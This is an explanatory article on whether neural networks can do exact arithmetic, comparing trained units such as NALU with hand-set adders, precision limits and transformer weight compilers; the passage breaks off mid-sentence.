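# Exact arithmetic in neural networks: training the weights or setting them by hand

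## What it means for a network to compute arithmetic exactly

An artificial neural network is a program that turns input numbers into output numbers through many multiplications and additions. The multipliers, called weights, determine what the network computes, and in almost every modern network a training procedure finds them from examples. Arithmetic is an unusual task for a network because people already know the rule it should follow, and for a small network they can often work out the necessary weights on paper. Researchers therefore use addition and multiplication to study whether training can produce a network that is always right, and how to tell if it has.

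In July 2025 a project called *Hill Space* presented "neural nets that do perfect arithmetic (to 10⁻¹⁶ precision)". Its networks learn their weights by training, under a formula that pushes each weight towards −1, 0 or 1. On the programmers' forum Hacker News, a reader called yorwba replied that the discovery amounted to the dot product of [a, b] and [1, 1] being a + b. (A dot product multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results, here a × 1 + b × 1.) Anyone who knows in advance that the job is to compute a + b, yorwba added, could skip the network. Another reader, tatjam, said that anyone could choose the weights by hand, and that the precision was no surprise, since the network carries out the same operations on the same processor as ordinary code. The real finding, tatjam guessed, might be that training finds the weights reliably if the functions involved are "stiff", meaning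 so steep that they act almost like a step. A third reader, trueismywork, answered that stiff functions are already well known in numerical computing and do not scale as training requires. One defender said the aim was to do arithmetic inside an architecture compatible with other neural networks, not just to compute the sum.

These are forum comments, and none of them reports an experiment. But the objection about hand-picked weights is clearly right that the weights [1, 1] perform addition and that nobody needs training to find them. It doesn't settle whether training would find those weights, or whether any of this helps a network that takes numbers in the form people write them.

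### Neurons, weights and training

A neuron in a neural network is a formula that multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function. ReLU, a common activation function, replaces a negative total with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. The sigmoid, another common one, maps any total to a number between 0 and 1 and flattens out at both ends. Without activation functions, a network would amount to a single weighted sum, however many layers it had.

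Training usually starts from random weights. A loss function turns the network's errors on the training examples into one number, such as the squared difference between the output and the right answer. Gradient descent then computes how the loss would change if each weight grew slightly, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times.

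A neuron with two inputs, no bias and no activation function can be trained to add. If both weights start at 0.5, it outputs 2.5 for the inputs 2 and 3, where the right answer is 5. The slope of the squared error is −10 for the first weight and −15 for the second. With a step size of 0.01, the weights move to 0.6 and 0.65, and the output rises to 3.15. Further steps on varied examples bring both weights close to 1. If both stop at 0.9999, the neuron outputs 4.9995 for 2 + 3, which rounds to the right integer, but its output for a million plus a million is 200 too low. Setting both weights to 1 by hand avoids this error.

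Large language models use a much bigger design called the transformer. It receives text as a sequence of tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters such as digits. According to the *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), the model maps each token to a list of numbers, a deep network adjusts these lists based on the surrounding tokens, and the model then outputs a probability for each possible next token. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model therefore produces the answer to a sum one token at a time, normally starting with the largest place value.

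### Numbers as values and numbers as digits

"Adding numbers" can mean two different problems here. In one, each number enters the network as a single real value. Addition is then a weighted sum, which is what a neuron computes before its activation function, and with the right weights the only error comes from rounding. The usual 64-bit number format keeps 53 binary digits of precision, so rounding changes a result by at most about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ of its size. The figure in the title of *Hill Space* is of that order. The format can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³, or 9,007,199,254,740,992, exactly. It cannot represent the next one, so even a network with perfect weights will get that number wrong, as will any other software that uses the format. Multiplication takes more than a weighted sum, but it has the same limit.

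In the other problem, numbers arrive as strings of digits, and the network has to produce digits as well. At each position, counting from the right, it must add the two digits and the incoming carry, write the last digit of the total, and carry 1 if the total reaches 10. No weighted sum does this, because the output jumps when the total goes from 9 to 10. A small change at the right end can also alter every digit to its left. For example, 55,555 + 44,444 is 99,999, but 55,555 + 44,445 is 100,000. A carry chain is a run of neighbouring positions through which one carry passes. A model that writes its answer from the left has to resolve the whole chain before it can produce the first digit.

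Neural networks approximate smooth functions well, but Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025), in *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*, note that networks trained on discrete operations, such as those in digit arithmetic, fail to generalise perfectly to new inputs. Rounding is a separate obstacle to exact arithmetic. According to *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2025), low-precision transformers cannot multiply integers or add long lists of numbers unless model size grows faster than any polynomial in the input length. At standard precision, much smaller models are enough.

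yorwba's main complaint was that *Hill Space* solves the real-value problem, while the difficulty people actually have with neural arithmetic lies with digit sequences, in general-purpose networks that must do other work as well. That seems fair. Perfect addition of real values is no evidence that a network can handle a carry.

### Exactness and average accuracy

A network is exact on a task if it gives the correct answer on every allowed input. A claim of exactness means little unless it specifies the allowed inputs, such as all pairs of 8-bit numbers or all pairs of whole numbers of any length. Accuracy, by contrast, is the share of correct answers on a sample.

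*Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes statistical learning from exact learning by what training tries to minimise. The loss on an input is 1 if the network gets it wrong and 0 otherwise. Statistical learning, the ordinary approach, minimises the average loss over inputs drawn from some distribution. Exact learning, a term from Dana Angluin's work in the 1980s, minimises the largest loss over all inputs. If all inputs are equally likely, a network that errs on one input in a billion has an average loss of one billionth and a largest loss of 1.

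Zhechev and Walas (2026), in *NCPU*, trained neural cellular automata to add binary numbers short enough that every possible pair can be tested. These automata are grids of cells in which one learned rule updates every cell from its neighbourhood. On random test inputs, the 4-bit adders reached 100% accuracy from all ten random starting points, as did the 8-bit adders in the better of two layouts. Zhechev and Walas then retrained several models with the same code and ran them on every pair. Eleven of thirteen 4-bit models were right on all 256 pairs, and the other two got one pair wrong each. The two 8-bit models got 7 and 6 of the 65,536 pairs wrong. A test on 1,000 random pairs would miss all seven errors about nine times in ten.

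György and colleagues argue that gaps like these are to be expected from random training data. Their best example, which is almost as simple as addition, has two candidate rules for comparing a pair of m-bit numbers, "the left number is greater than or equal to the right" and "the left number is greater than the right". A single neuron with a threshold can compute either rule. The rules disagree only when the numbers are equal, which for random 32-bit numbers happens about once in 4.3 billion examples, so the wrong rule has almost perfect average accuracy. Until an equal pair turns up, both rules fit the training data equally well. György and colleagues prove that with fewer than 2^(m−1) random examples, any learning method will fail to identify at least one of the two rules with a probability of at least one quarter. Collecting data with better coverage does not obviously help, since the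 random examples already come from the entire input space and both answers occur about equally often.

The result depends on the examples being random. A teacher who knows the rule can choose them instead. György and colleagues show that 2d + 2 well-chosen examples, where d is the number of input bits, are enough for one type of learner, the maximum-margin classifier. They expect a general neural network to do poorly on such a small set.

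Addition has rare cases of the same kind. A carry passes through a decimal position only if the two digits there sum to 9, which happens for one random pair in ten. For a carry to pass through ten given positions, all ten pairs must sum to 9, which happens once in ten billion random sums. The Neural GPU, a network design from 2015, seems to have had trouble with such rare cases. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) reports that it handled random binary problems 100 times longer than those in its training data, but that later tests exposed failures on long carries and symmetric inputs.

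The best language models now rarely make mistakes in arithmetic. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) tested ten of them on 220 problems, which were sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 217 correctly, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 216 and Gemini 4 Argon 207. All three got every product right and erred only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. The three wrong answers from GPT-6.1 Sol were complete and had the same form as its correct ones, so a user could not have spotted the errors from the answers alone. György and colleagues (2025) described frontier systems as regularly failing on easy problems. On this evidence, that description is out of date for arithmetic, but their logical point still holds, because even a score of 220 out of 220 would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an error rate of roughly 1.4% on problems of the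 same kind.

György and colleagues grant that larger models could become reliable for all practical purposes. But they argue that once such systems act more independently, even an unlikely error is unacceptable if it can lead to catastrophe. How much this argument matters depends on the use, and for most people's sums an accuracy of 217 out of 220 is enough.

They also consider handing the formal part of a problem to conventional software, which is close to yorwba's advice to leave out the network. But they argue that something must still translate the question into symbols, and that a learned model does this when the question is in ordinary language. One translator into formal mathematics that they cite was correct 76% of the time on material like its training data and 46% on other material. This is a good argument for wanting exactness from systems that read language, but a much weaker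 one for wanting it from a network whose only job is to add, since a calculator already does that.

### Whether the weights exist, whether training finds them, whether anyone can tell

A claim that some type of network can add exactly may mean only that suitable weights exist, which a single working example proves. For real values, the weights [1, 1] work. For digits, a designer can copy a circuit of logic gates into a network. For example, a neuron that outputs 1 when a + b − 1.5 is positive, and 0 otherwise, is an AND gate for two bits. Circuits can add and multiply numbers of any fixed length, so networks can too.

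Training may not reach such weights. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared the predictions of seven theories of transformers with experiments on small transformers and large language models. Predictions that a task would be hard held up much better than predictions that it would be easy. The latter tend to rest on constructions that theorists made by hand, which training is not guaranteed to find. For example, several of the theories predict that parity (deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones) is easy, yet the transformers failed to fit even their training data. Altabaa and colleagues interpret this as a sign of an obstacle in optimisation rather than a limit on what the architecture can express.

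The training method can determine what a network learns. *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication*, from the University of Chicago, describes a transformer that formed an efficient internal structure for multiplying digit by digit when trained with a method called implicit chain of thought. A model with standard training never developed that structure. György and colleagues cite a 2023 demonstration by Van den Broeck that a transformer whose starting weights solved a logic problem exactly could lose that exactness after further training on instances of the same problem.

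tatjam's guess about stiff functions belongs here. If steep functions make training settle reliably on −1, 0 and 1, that is a result about training, and it would stand even though anyone could have written the same weights down.

Confirming that a finished network is exact can be harder than building it. All 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers can be tested quickly, but numbers of up to ten digits form 10²⁰ pairs, which would take more than 3,000 years to check at a billion tests a second. If the task allows numbers of any length, no finite set of tests is enough, and exactness has to be proved from how the network works. Mohsenvand designed the calculation so that each step reads one of only 2,446 possible views of the working. Checking those views therefore covers sums of every length, provided that the conventional program around the network is correct. Papazov and colleagues instead trained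 small networks freely and then extracted a finite table of rules from each. They proved that the extracted tables add and multiply correctly on inputs of any length. Extending the proof to the trained networks themselves requires further assumptions, which they support with experiments.

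## How to set the weights by hand

A neuron without an activation function adds two real values with the weights [1, 1] and subtracts them with [1, −1]. A ReLU after the sum would turn negative results into 0, so 3 − 5 would come out as 0. To avoid this, one neuron can compute ReLU(a − b) and another ReLU(b − a). Subtracting the second output from the first gives a − b, whatever its sign.

No choice of weights makes such a neuron multiply, because doubling both inputs doubles their weighted sum but quadruples their product. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, since log a + log b = log(ab). A network that takes the exponential of a weighted sum of logarithms therefore multiplies with the weights [1, 1] and divides with [1, −1]. For 6 × 7, the logarithms are about 1.792 and 1.946, and the exponential of their sum is 42.

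The method fails if either input is zero or negative, because only positive numbers have real logarithms. A designer can use absolute values instead and add parts to the network that work out the sign and handle zero. Rounding can also make large products inexact, because an absolute error in the sum of the logarithms becomes a relative error in the product. For a product near 10¹⁵, the sum is about 34.5, which the 64-bit format can round by up to 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁵. The product may then be off by several units, whereas ordinary multiplication would give the exact whole number.

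A network whose activation function squares its input can multiply exactly, even when the numbers are zero or negative, because ab is half of (a + b)² − a² − b². For 6 and −7, this is half of 1 − 36 − 49, or −42. *Why ReLU?* (2026) gives a more general identity for building exact products from other polynomial activation functions. A ReLU network's output is piecewise linear, so it can only approximate a square. According to *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023), the number of layers must grow in proportion to log(1/ε) to reduce the error to ε. ReLU networks can, however, multiply exactly if the numbers are given as binary digits.

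### A carry and a digit at each position

Digit arithmetic needs neurons whose output jumps from 0 to 1. Let step(z) be 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A neuron with this activation function is often called a perceptron. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) builds logic gates from perceptrons, using the addition of two-digit binary numbers as its example. Two-input gates are slightly awkward for this, because the left position has three bits to add (two digits and a carry).

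A neuron can take all three at once. If a and b are the digits at some position and c is the incoming carry, two neurons are enough:

- carry out = step(a + b + c − 1.5)
- digit = step(a + b + c − 2 × carry out − 0.5)

The total a + b + c is 0, 1, 2 or 3. The carry neuron outputs 1 for a total of 2 or 3. The digit neuron subtracts 2 in those cases, which leaves 0 or 1, and its threshold of 0.5 separates the two. The calculation for 011 + 001 (3 + 1 in decimal) runs from right to left as follows.

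| Position | a, b, c | Total | Carry out | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | step(2 − 1.5) = 1 | step(2 − 2 − 0.5) = 0 |
| Twos | 1, 0, 1 | 2 | step(2 − 1.5) = 1 | step(2 − 2 − 0.5) = 0 |
| Fours | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | step(1 − 1.5) = 0 | step(1 − 0 − 0.5) = 1 |

The digits, read from the bottom row up, are 100, which is binary for 4. Engineers call this a ripple adder because the carry moves through the positions one after another. For decimal digits, the carry threshold becomes 9.5 and the output digit is the total minus 10 times the carry.

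An adder for n-bit numbers has 2n such neurons, plus any that a strictly layered network needs to pass later digits forward. Its weights are 1 and −2 however long the numbers are, and no total exceeds 3. Every total is 0.5 away from the nearest threshold, so small errors in the inputs disappear at the next step. This is why a steep enough sigmoid can replace the step function. The drawback is that the network must be deep, because each carry depends on the one before it. Adding 64-bit numbers requires 65 layers.

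### The same two neurons in a loop

A recurrent network uses some of its outputs as inputs at the next time step. If it receives one pair of digits per step, starting from the right, and stores the carry, the same two neurons can handle every position. The table above then shows one pair of neurons at three time steps. After the last digits, the network receives a pair of zeros and outputs any remaining carry.

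This adder is exact for numbers of any length. The stored carry starts correctly at 0, and the formulas are right for all eight combinations of a, b and c, so if the carry is correct at one step, it is correct at the next. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) also presents an exact recurrent solution for digits in this order, although a search procedure found that network.

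Such a loop cannot multiply numbers of any length. To multiply 2^k by itself, the network reads a 1 in position k of both numbers and then only zeros, and it has to output a 1 exactly k steps later, so it must store k. But k can be arbitrarily large, and a fixed set of neurons that output 0 or 1 has only finitely many states. The network therefore needs memory that grows with the length of the numbers.

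### An adder with one hidden layer

A designer can also avoid waiting for carries by computing every digit of the answer directly from the inputs. This takes one hidden layer (a layer of neurons between input and output) and much larger weights.

Number the positions from 0 at the right, and let a_j and b_j be the digits at position j. For output digit i, form the weighted sum

N = Σ_{j≤i} 2^j (a_j + b_j),

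which is the sum of the two numbers with everything to the left of position i cut off. Three hidden neurons compare N with multiples of 2^i:

- h1 = 1 if N ≥ 2^i, otherwise 0
- h2 = 1 if N ≥ 2 × 2^i, otherwise 0
- h3 = 1 if N ≥ 3 × 2^i, otherwise 0

The output digit is h1 − h2 + h3, a weighted sum with weights 1, −1 and 1. (To write the comparisons with the step function, set each bias to 0.5 minus the threshold.)

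Cutting off the higher positions does no harm, because they contribute only multiples of 2^(i+1), which cannot change digit i. Each of the two shortened numbers is at most 2^(i+1) − 1, so N is less than 4 × 2^i. It therefore contains 2^i either 0, 1, 2 or 3 whole times, and digit i is 1 exactly when this count is odd. As N passes the three thresholds, the output changes from 0 to 1, back to 0 and then to 1 again, as required. For 011 + 001:

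| Output digit | N | Thresholds | h1, h2, h3 | h1 − h2 + h3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 + 2 × (1 + 0) = 4 | 2, 4, 6 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 + 4 × (0 + 0) = 4 | 4, 8, 12 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

The answer is again 100. The neuron h3 matters when both digits are 1 and there is also a carry. For example, in 011 + 011, N is 6 for digit 1, so all three neurons output 1 and the digit is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. The full answer is 110, or 6.

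The whole adder needs 3n − 1 hidden neurons. Each position needs three, except the rightmost, which needs only two because its sum never reaches the third threshold. The extra digit at the left end of the answer needs no hidden neurons of its own because it equals h2 of the position to its right.

*Arithmetic Perceptrons* (Cannas, 1995) already constructed a network with one hidden layer that adds two N-bit binary numbers, and derived exact weights and thresholds for several architectures and any N. The paper notes that the structures extend easily to operations such as subtraction. In the version above, subtraction needs no new neurons. The weights on b change from 2^j to −2^j, and the three thresholds move to −2^i, 0 and 2^i. For 100 − 001, the weighted sums for digits 0, 1 and 2 are then −1, −1 and 3, and the outputs are 1, 1 and 0. This gives 011, or 3.

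*Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* contains the same adder in ReLU form. For an integer z, ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z) is 1 if z is at least 0 and 0 otherwise, so two ReLU neurons can replace each threshold, making six per output digit. The paper's total is 8d hidden neurons for d-bit numbers, including some that clear the memory slot that receives the answer.

### Where large weights run out of precision

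In the one-layer adder, the weights double with each position. For 64-bit numbers, the largest would be 2⁶³, or about 9.2 × 10¹⁸. Floating-point formats represent powers of two exactly, but N must also be exact, and it can be nearly 4 × 2^i. The usual 64-bit format represents every integer exactly only up to 2⁵³, so this adder is safe only for numbers of up to 52 bits.

With 53 bits, the one-layer adder can fail. The sum of 2⁵³ − 1 and 2⁵² is 3 × 2⁵² − 1, one below the highest threshold for digit 52. The format cannot represent this odd number, so a computer that adds up N before subtracting the threshold rounds it to 3 × 2⁵². The neuron h3 then outputs 1 instead of 0, and the digit is wrong. The safe length is 23 bits in the 32-bit format and 7 bits in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, if the totals also use bfloat16. For the leftmost digits, N is a + b as a single real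 value, so the one-layer adder is subject to the precision limit of real-value addition. The ripple adder solves the same problem with totals no larger than 3.

Rescaling the weights does not reduce the precision needed, which depends on the ratio between the largest and smallest weight. *Constant Depth Threshold Circuits For Exhaustive Epistasis Detection* (2026) proposes a circuit for summing many binary numbers at once, with weights that halve with each position to the right of the output digit. This makes the largest weight 1 and the thresholds small whole numbers, but it leaves the ratio unchanged.

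Dividing the numbers into blocks keeps the weights small without requiring a layer for every bit. A 64-bit adder can use four 16-bit blocks, each of which adds its own digits with the one-layer method and passes a single carry to the next. No weight then exceeds 2¹⁵, every total fits easily into the 32-bit format, and the network needs only four hidden layers instead of 64.

### Small weights and more neurons

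Many papers, mostly from around 1990, study how few layers arithmetic needs if the weights have to stay small. For example, a single threshold neuron can decide whether one n-bit number is at least as large as another, but Alon and Bruck note in *Explicit Constructions of Depth-2 Majority Circuits for Comparison and Addition* that its weights must grow exponentially with n. Earlier proofs had established that two layers of neurons with weights of only 1 and −1 can compare and add, using a number of neurons that grows as a power of n. Alon and Bruck constructed these networks explicitly, which the earlier proofs had not done.

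Alon and Bruck's adder uses the fact that a carry reaches the leftmost position exactly when it starts at a position where both digits are 1 and, at every position between there and the left end, exactly one of the two digits is 1. For each possible starting position, they construct a polynomial that is very large when every position in between has exactly one 1, and comparatively tiny otherwise. They multiply each polynomial by a factor that is zero unless both starting digits are 1, add up the products, and compare the sum with a threshold to get the carry.

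Alon and Bruck suggest that such constructions could be practical for designing shallow circuits, but this version is probably too large to be practical. It uses a parameter q of at least 4n⁴, and most of the polynomials have nearly q terms. For 32-bit numbers, q is more than four million, while the one-layer adder with large weights has 95 hidden neurons.

Any threshold circuit can use smaller weights if it has more neurons. Goldmann and Karpinski (1992), in *Simulating Threshold Circuits by Majority Circuits*, prove that every threshold circuit of depth d has an equivalent of depth d + 1 built from majority gates, which count votes for and against. *On Algebraic Constructions of Neural Networks with Small Weights* (2022) aims to go further by replacing weights that grow moderately with n with weights of constant size, while increasing the size of the circuit by at most a constant factor.

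The school method multiplies two binary numbers by forming rows with AND gates and then adding the rows. For 11 × 11 in binary, or 3 × 3, the rows are 11 and 110, and their sum is 1001, or 9. Two n-bit numbers produce n rows, so a shallow multiplier has to add many numbers in few layers. Siu and Bruck, in *Neural computation of arithmetic functions*, showed that four layers can multiply two n-bit numbers with a moderate number of neurons, and that each weight needs a number of bits proportional to log n instead of n. *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers* (2020) cites a later result by Siu and Roychowdhury that reduces the depth to three layers for multiplication and two for the summation alone.

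Addition takes even fewer resources if each digit may be −1, 0 or 1. Most numbers can be written in several ways using these digits, and a designer can choose among them so that each carry affects only nearby digits. A network with two layers, small weights and a number of neurons proportional to n can then add two n-digit numbers. But converting the sum back to ordinary binary involves a carry chain again.

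### Replacing the gates of a circuit one by one

These adders exploit special properties of addition. A more general method starts from any circuit that computes the desired function and replaces each gate with a small block of neurons. Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025), in *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning*, work this out for ReLU networks. For inputs of 0 or 1, the basic gates are:

- NOT a = ReLU(1 − a)
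- a AND b = ReLU(a + b − 1)
- a OR b = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)
- a XOR b = ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1)
- a NAND b = ReLU(1 − ReLU(a + b − 1))

XOR is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and NAND is the opposite of AND. NAND gates alone can implement any logical function, so the NAND formula would be enough, but using the other formulas as well gives smaller networks. The network is wired like the circuit, and its size grows with the number of gates.

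Their adder applies one operation repeatedly to a pair of binary numbers. XOR adds the digits at each position without carrying, AND finds the positions that produce a carry, and a shift moves those carries one place to the left. The two results replace the original pair. Starting from 0001 and 0111, or 1 and 7, the pairs are:

1. 0110 and 0010
2. 0100 and 0100
3. 0000 and 1000
4. 1000 and 0000

The answer is 1000 in binary, or 8. Four repetitions are always enough for 4-bit numbers, because a carry can travel at most four places. For B-bit numbers, the network has B layers of 2B neurons, and it drops any carry beyond the left end, as computer hardware commonly does. Kratsios and colleagues build multiplication from shifts, AND gates and this adder. The width and depth of the multiplication network both grow roughly with the square of B.

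All the values in the adder are small whole numbers, so nothing needs rounding. But ReLU does not remove small errors the way a step function does. If both inputs to an AND gate are 0.9 instead of 1, its output is 0.8, and another AND gate fed with two such outputs gives 0.6. The ReLU adder therefore needs exact inputs and weights to be exact, whereas the ripple adder with step functions would tolerate slightly wrong ones.

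Kratsios and colleagues also prove that a ReLU network of depth 4 can reproduce any function on inputs of finite precision. The network stores an answer for every possible input, so it is almost trivial that suitable weights exist for any finite task, but they call the worst-case size "wildly infeasible". For two 8-bit numbers, such a table has 65,536 entries, while the one-layer adder has 23 hidden neurons. Using a known algorithm keeps the network small and lets a reader check it. Neither the proof nor a network built this way is evidence about what training would find.

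The table compares the adders for two n-bit numbers. Its last column gives the limit that rounding sets when the network runs in the usual 64-bit format.

| Adder | Depth | Neurons | Largest weight on an input | Limit from rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single neuron, real values | 1 layer | 1 | 1 | Sums up to 2⁵³ |
| Ripple adder | n + 1 layers | 2n | 2 | None |
| Recurrent adder | n + 1 time steps | 2 | 2 | None |
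| One hidden layer, step functions | 1 hidden layer | 3n − 1 | 2^(n−1) | 52 bits |
| One hidden layer, ReLU | 1 hidden layer | 8n | 2^(n−1) | 52 bits |
| Repeated XOR and AND, ReLU | n layers | 2n per layer | 2 | None |
| Weights of 1 and −1 only | 2 layers | Grows as a power of n | 1 | None in practice |

If the only goal is a correct adder, few designs are better than the recurrent version. The others are worth considering when a network has to answer in a fixed number of layers, as a transformer does for each token it produces.

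### Compilers that write transformer weights

Transformers contain ordinary layers of neurons and attention, which lets each position in the text collect information from other positions. Setting attention weights by hand is laborious. RASP, a small programming language from 2021, makes it easier by offering only operations that a transformer can carry out. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights.

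*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) outlines how a compiler turns a program into transformer weights. Operations that treat each position separately become weights in the ordinary layers. Operations that combine positions use "hard" attention, which selects positions by a yes-or-no rule instead of blending them. Each variable in the program has its own directions in the lists of numbers that the transformer processes, so the variables do not interfere. The compiler then uses rules of thumb to assign the pieces to layers.

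Tracr was built to supply test cases for interpretability research, the study of how trained networks reach their answers. Researchers can try their methods on a compiled model whose algorithm they already know. *Tracr* says that compiled models are less expressive, efficient and realistic than trained ones, and that nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way.

*Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* took a more general approach the same year. Its hand-set transformer runs in a loop, and each pass executes one instruction of a program that is part of the input. It calculates memory addresses with the one-layer adder described above. The paper also describes a 12-layer calculator, but not all of its operations are exact. It multiplies matrices using a nearly linear part of the attention function, which leaves an error that a larger constant reduces but does not remove.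 Reciprocals and square roots have errors that shrink as the designer adds attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer.

Later machines are more compact. *Loom* (2026) describes one by Tzamos, a 7-layer transformer that represents each token with only 36 numbers. It can run programs in WebAssembly, a low-level code format for web browsers. A transformer that only adds can be much smaller. Language models can now write such weights too, and in *Spec2Weights* (2026) they do so from a plain-language specification.

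Other compilers put a hand-designed machine inside an existing language model. According to *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026), QwenPU and Qwenputer both compile a processor into Qwen3.5-4B. This weakens compatibility with other neural networks as an argument for *Hill Space*, because a designer can get that compatibility without training the arithmetic part. LM2 extends the QwenPU compiler to embed a trained network in the host model. To keep every sum exact in the host's number format, it limits the width of each layer and the number of inputs per neuron, and the embedded network has to learn its weights under these limits.

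## Training units whose weights are pushed towards −1, 0 and 1

If training leaves a weight at 0.999 instead of 1, the neuron's output is off by 0.01 on an input of 10 and by 1,000 on an input of a million. On training examples between 0 and 10, the squared error is at most 0.0001, so the error is hard to detect from the loss.

Activation functions make the problem worse. In *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*, Trask, Hill and colleagues (2018) trained small networks to output the number they received. For each activation function, they trained 100 networks with three hidden layers of eight neurons on numbers from −5 to 5, then tested them on numbers from −20 to 20. With every nonlinear activation function, the average error rose steeply outside the training range. Sigmoid and tanh failed consistently, while PReLU, a variant of ReLU that can become almost a straight line, did somewhat better.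 Suitable weights exist for some of these networks (for ReLU, x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)), but training did not find them. Within the training range, many slightly bent curves fit the examples about as well as the straight line does.

The obvious fix for addition is to use a layer without an activation function. Its weights still have to reach 1, however, and one common training practice prevents this.

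### Weight decay and the best weight

Weight decay adds a penalty to the loss that grows with the square of each weight, in order to discourage large weights. Suppose a neuron has to add two independent inputs, each with mean 0 and variance s. A weight w on one of them contributes s(w − 1)² to the mean squared error. With a penalty of λw², the part of the loss that depends on this weight is

s(w − 1)² + λw².

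Its slope, 2s(w − 1) + 2λw, is zero at

w = s / (s + λ).

For s = 1 and λ = 0.001, the best weight is 0.999, the value in the example above. More data or longer training will not correct it, because the loss is lowest at 0.999. Spreading the inputs ten times as widely raises s to 100, but raises the best weight only to 0.99999.

Without weight decay, the lowest point is at exactly 1, and gradient descent approaches it quickly. With s = 1 and a step size of 0.01, each step removes 2% of the remaining error, so after 1,000 steps the error is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ times the initial error.

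### The NALU formula

Trask and colleagues wanted a layer whose weights are −1, 0 or 1, so that it can only subtract, ignore or add its inputs. Gradient descent changes weights by small amounts, so it cannot train weights restricted to exactly these three values. They therefore calculated each weight from two unrestricted parameters.

The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1 and flattens out at both ends, so a large positive or negative parameter Ŵ gives a weight close to 1 or −1. But tanh is steepest at 0, where a third flat region would be needed. Multiplying it by a sigmoid σ of a second parameter M̂ provides one, since the sigmoid flattens out at 0 and at 1:

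W = tanh(Ŵ) · σ(M̂).

With Ŵ = 5 and M̂ = 5, the weight is 0.993. Changing only Ŵ to −5 gives −0.993, and changing only M̂ to −5 gives 0.007. A layer with such weights, no bias and no activation function is called a neural accumulator, or NAC. According to tatjam's comment, *Hill Space* cites the paper that introduced the NAC.

The neural arithmetic logic unit, or NALU, adds a path for multiplication. One path computes the ordinary weighted sum a = Wx. The other applies the same weights to logarithms:

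m = exp(W log(|x| + ε)).

As in the hand-set version, weights of 1 multiply and weights of −1 divide. The small constant ε avoids the logarithm of zero. Because of the absolute value, the product of −2 and 3 comes out as 6, not −6. A gate g = σ(Gx), with its own trained weights G, combines the two paths:

y = g · a + (1 − g) · m.

A gate of 1 gives the sum and a gate of 0 gives the product. A gate between 0 and 1 gives a mixture that can look right on small numbers. With a gate of 0.999, the output for 2 and 3 is 5.001, close to the correct sum. For 1,000 and 1,000 it is 2,998 instead of 2,000, because a thousandth of the product is 1,000.

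Trask and colleagues reported errors on a scale where 100 is the error of an untrained network and 0 is perfect. Outside the training range, the NALU scored 0.0 on addition, subtraction and multiplication and 0.7 on division. The best conventional network scored 42.6 on addition. But a layer without any activation function also scored 0.0 on addition and subtraction, so the new formula was needed only for multiplication and division. Mistry, Farrahi and Hare (2022), in *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules*, point out that the scale makes the errors of trained networks seem small, because an untrained network is usually very bad.

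The units were meant to be parts of larger networks, where the early results were more impressive. In one experiment, a network saw ten images of handwritten digits in a row and learned to output their sum without being told which digit each image showed. On rows of 1,000 images, where the sum is around 4,500, the version with a NAC was off by 57 on average, while an LSTM, a standard recurrent network, was off by 8,812. The NAC version was still far from exact, partly because it misread some digits.

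### How large the parameters have to be

Neither tanh nor the sigmoid ever reaches 1, so no finite parameters give a weight of exactly 1 in exact arithmetic. But a computer rounds the values it stores. Just below 1, neighbouring 64-bit floating-point numbers are 2⁻⁵³ apart, so a value rounds to 1 if it is less than 2⁻⁵⁴ (about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷) below 1.

For large parameters, tanh(Ŵ) falls short of 1 by about 2e^(−2Ŵ), and σ(M̂) by about e^(−M̂). Setting each gap equal to 2⁻⁵⁴ gives

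- Ŵ = (55 ln 2) / 2 ≈ 19.1
- M̂ = 54 ln 2 ≈ 37.4

Both parameters must be at least this large. (Software that computes the sigmoid as 1/(1 + e^(−M̂)) reaches 1 slightly earlier, at 36.7, because the denominator rounds first.) In the 32-bit format, 9.0 and 17.3 are enough.

The slopes of W with respect to its two parameters are

- ∂W/∂Ŵ = (1 − tanh²(Ŵ)) · σ(M̂)
- ∂W/∂M̂ = tanh(Ŵ) · σ(M̂) · (1 − σ(M̂))

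Where tanh and σ round to 1, their derivatives are about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ and 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷. Software normally computes these derivatives from the rounded values, which makes both exactly 0. Gradient descent can then no longer move the weight away from 1, which helps if 1 is correct but otherwise leaves the weight stuck at the wrong value.

Progress slows down long before that. Suppose Ŵ is already large, so that W is practically σ(M̂), and let s = 1. The slope of the loss with respect to W is 2(W − 1), which shrinks as W approaches 1, and the chain rule multiplies it by the shrinking slope of the sigmoid. The result is about −2e^(−2M̂), or only −4 × 10⁻⁹ at M̂ = 10. If t is the number of steps times the step size, the remaining error after long training is roughly

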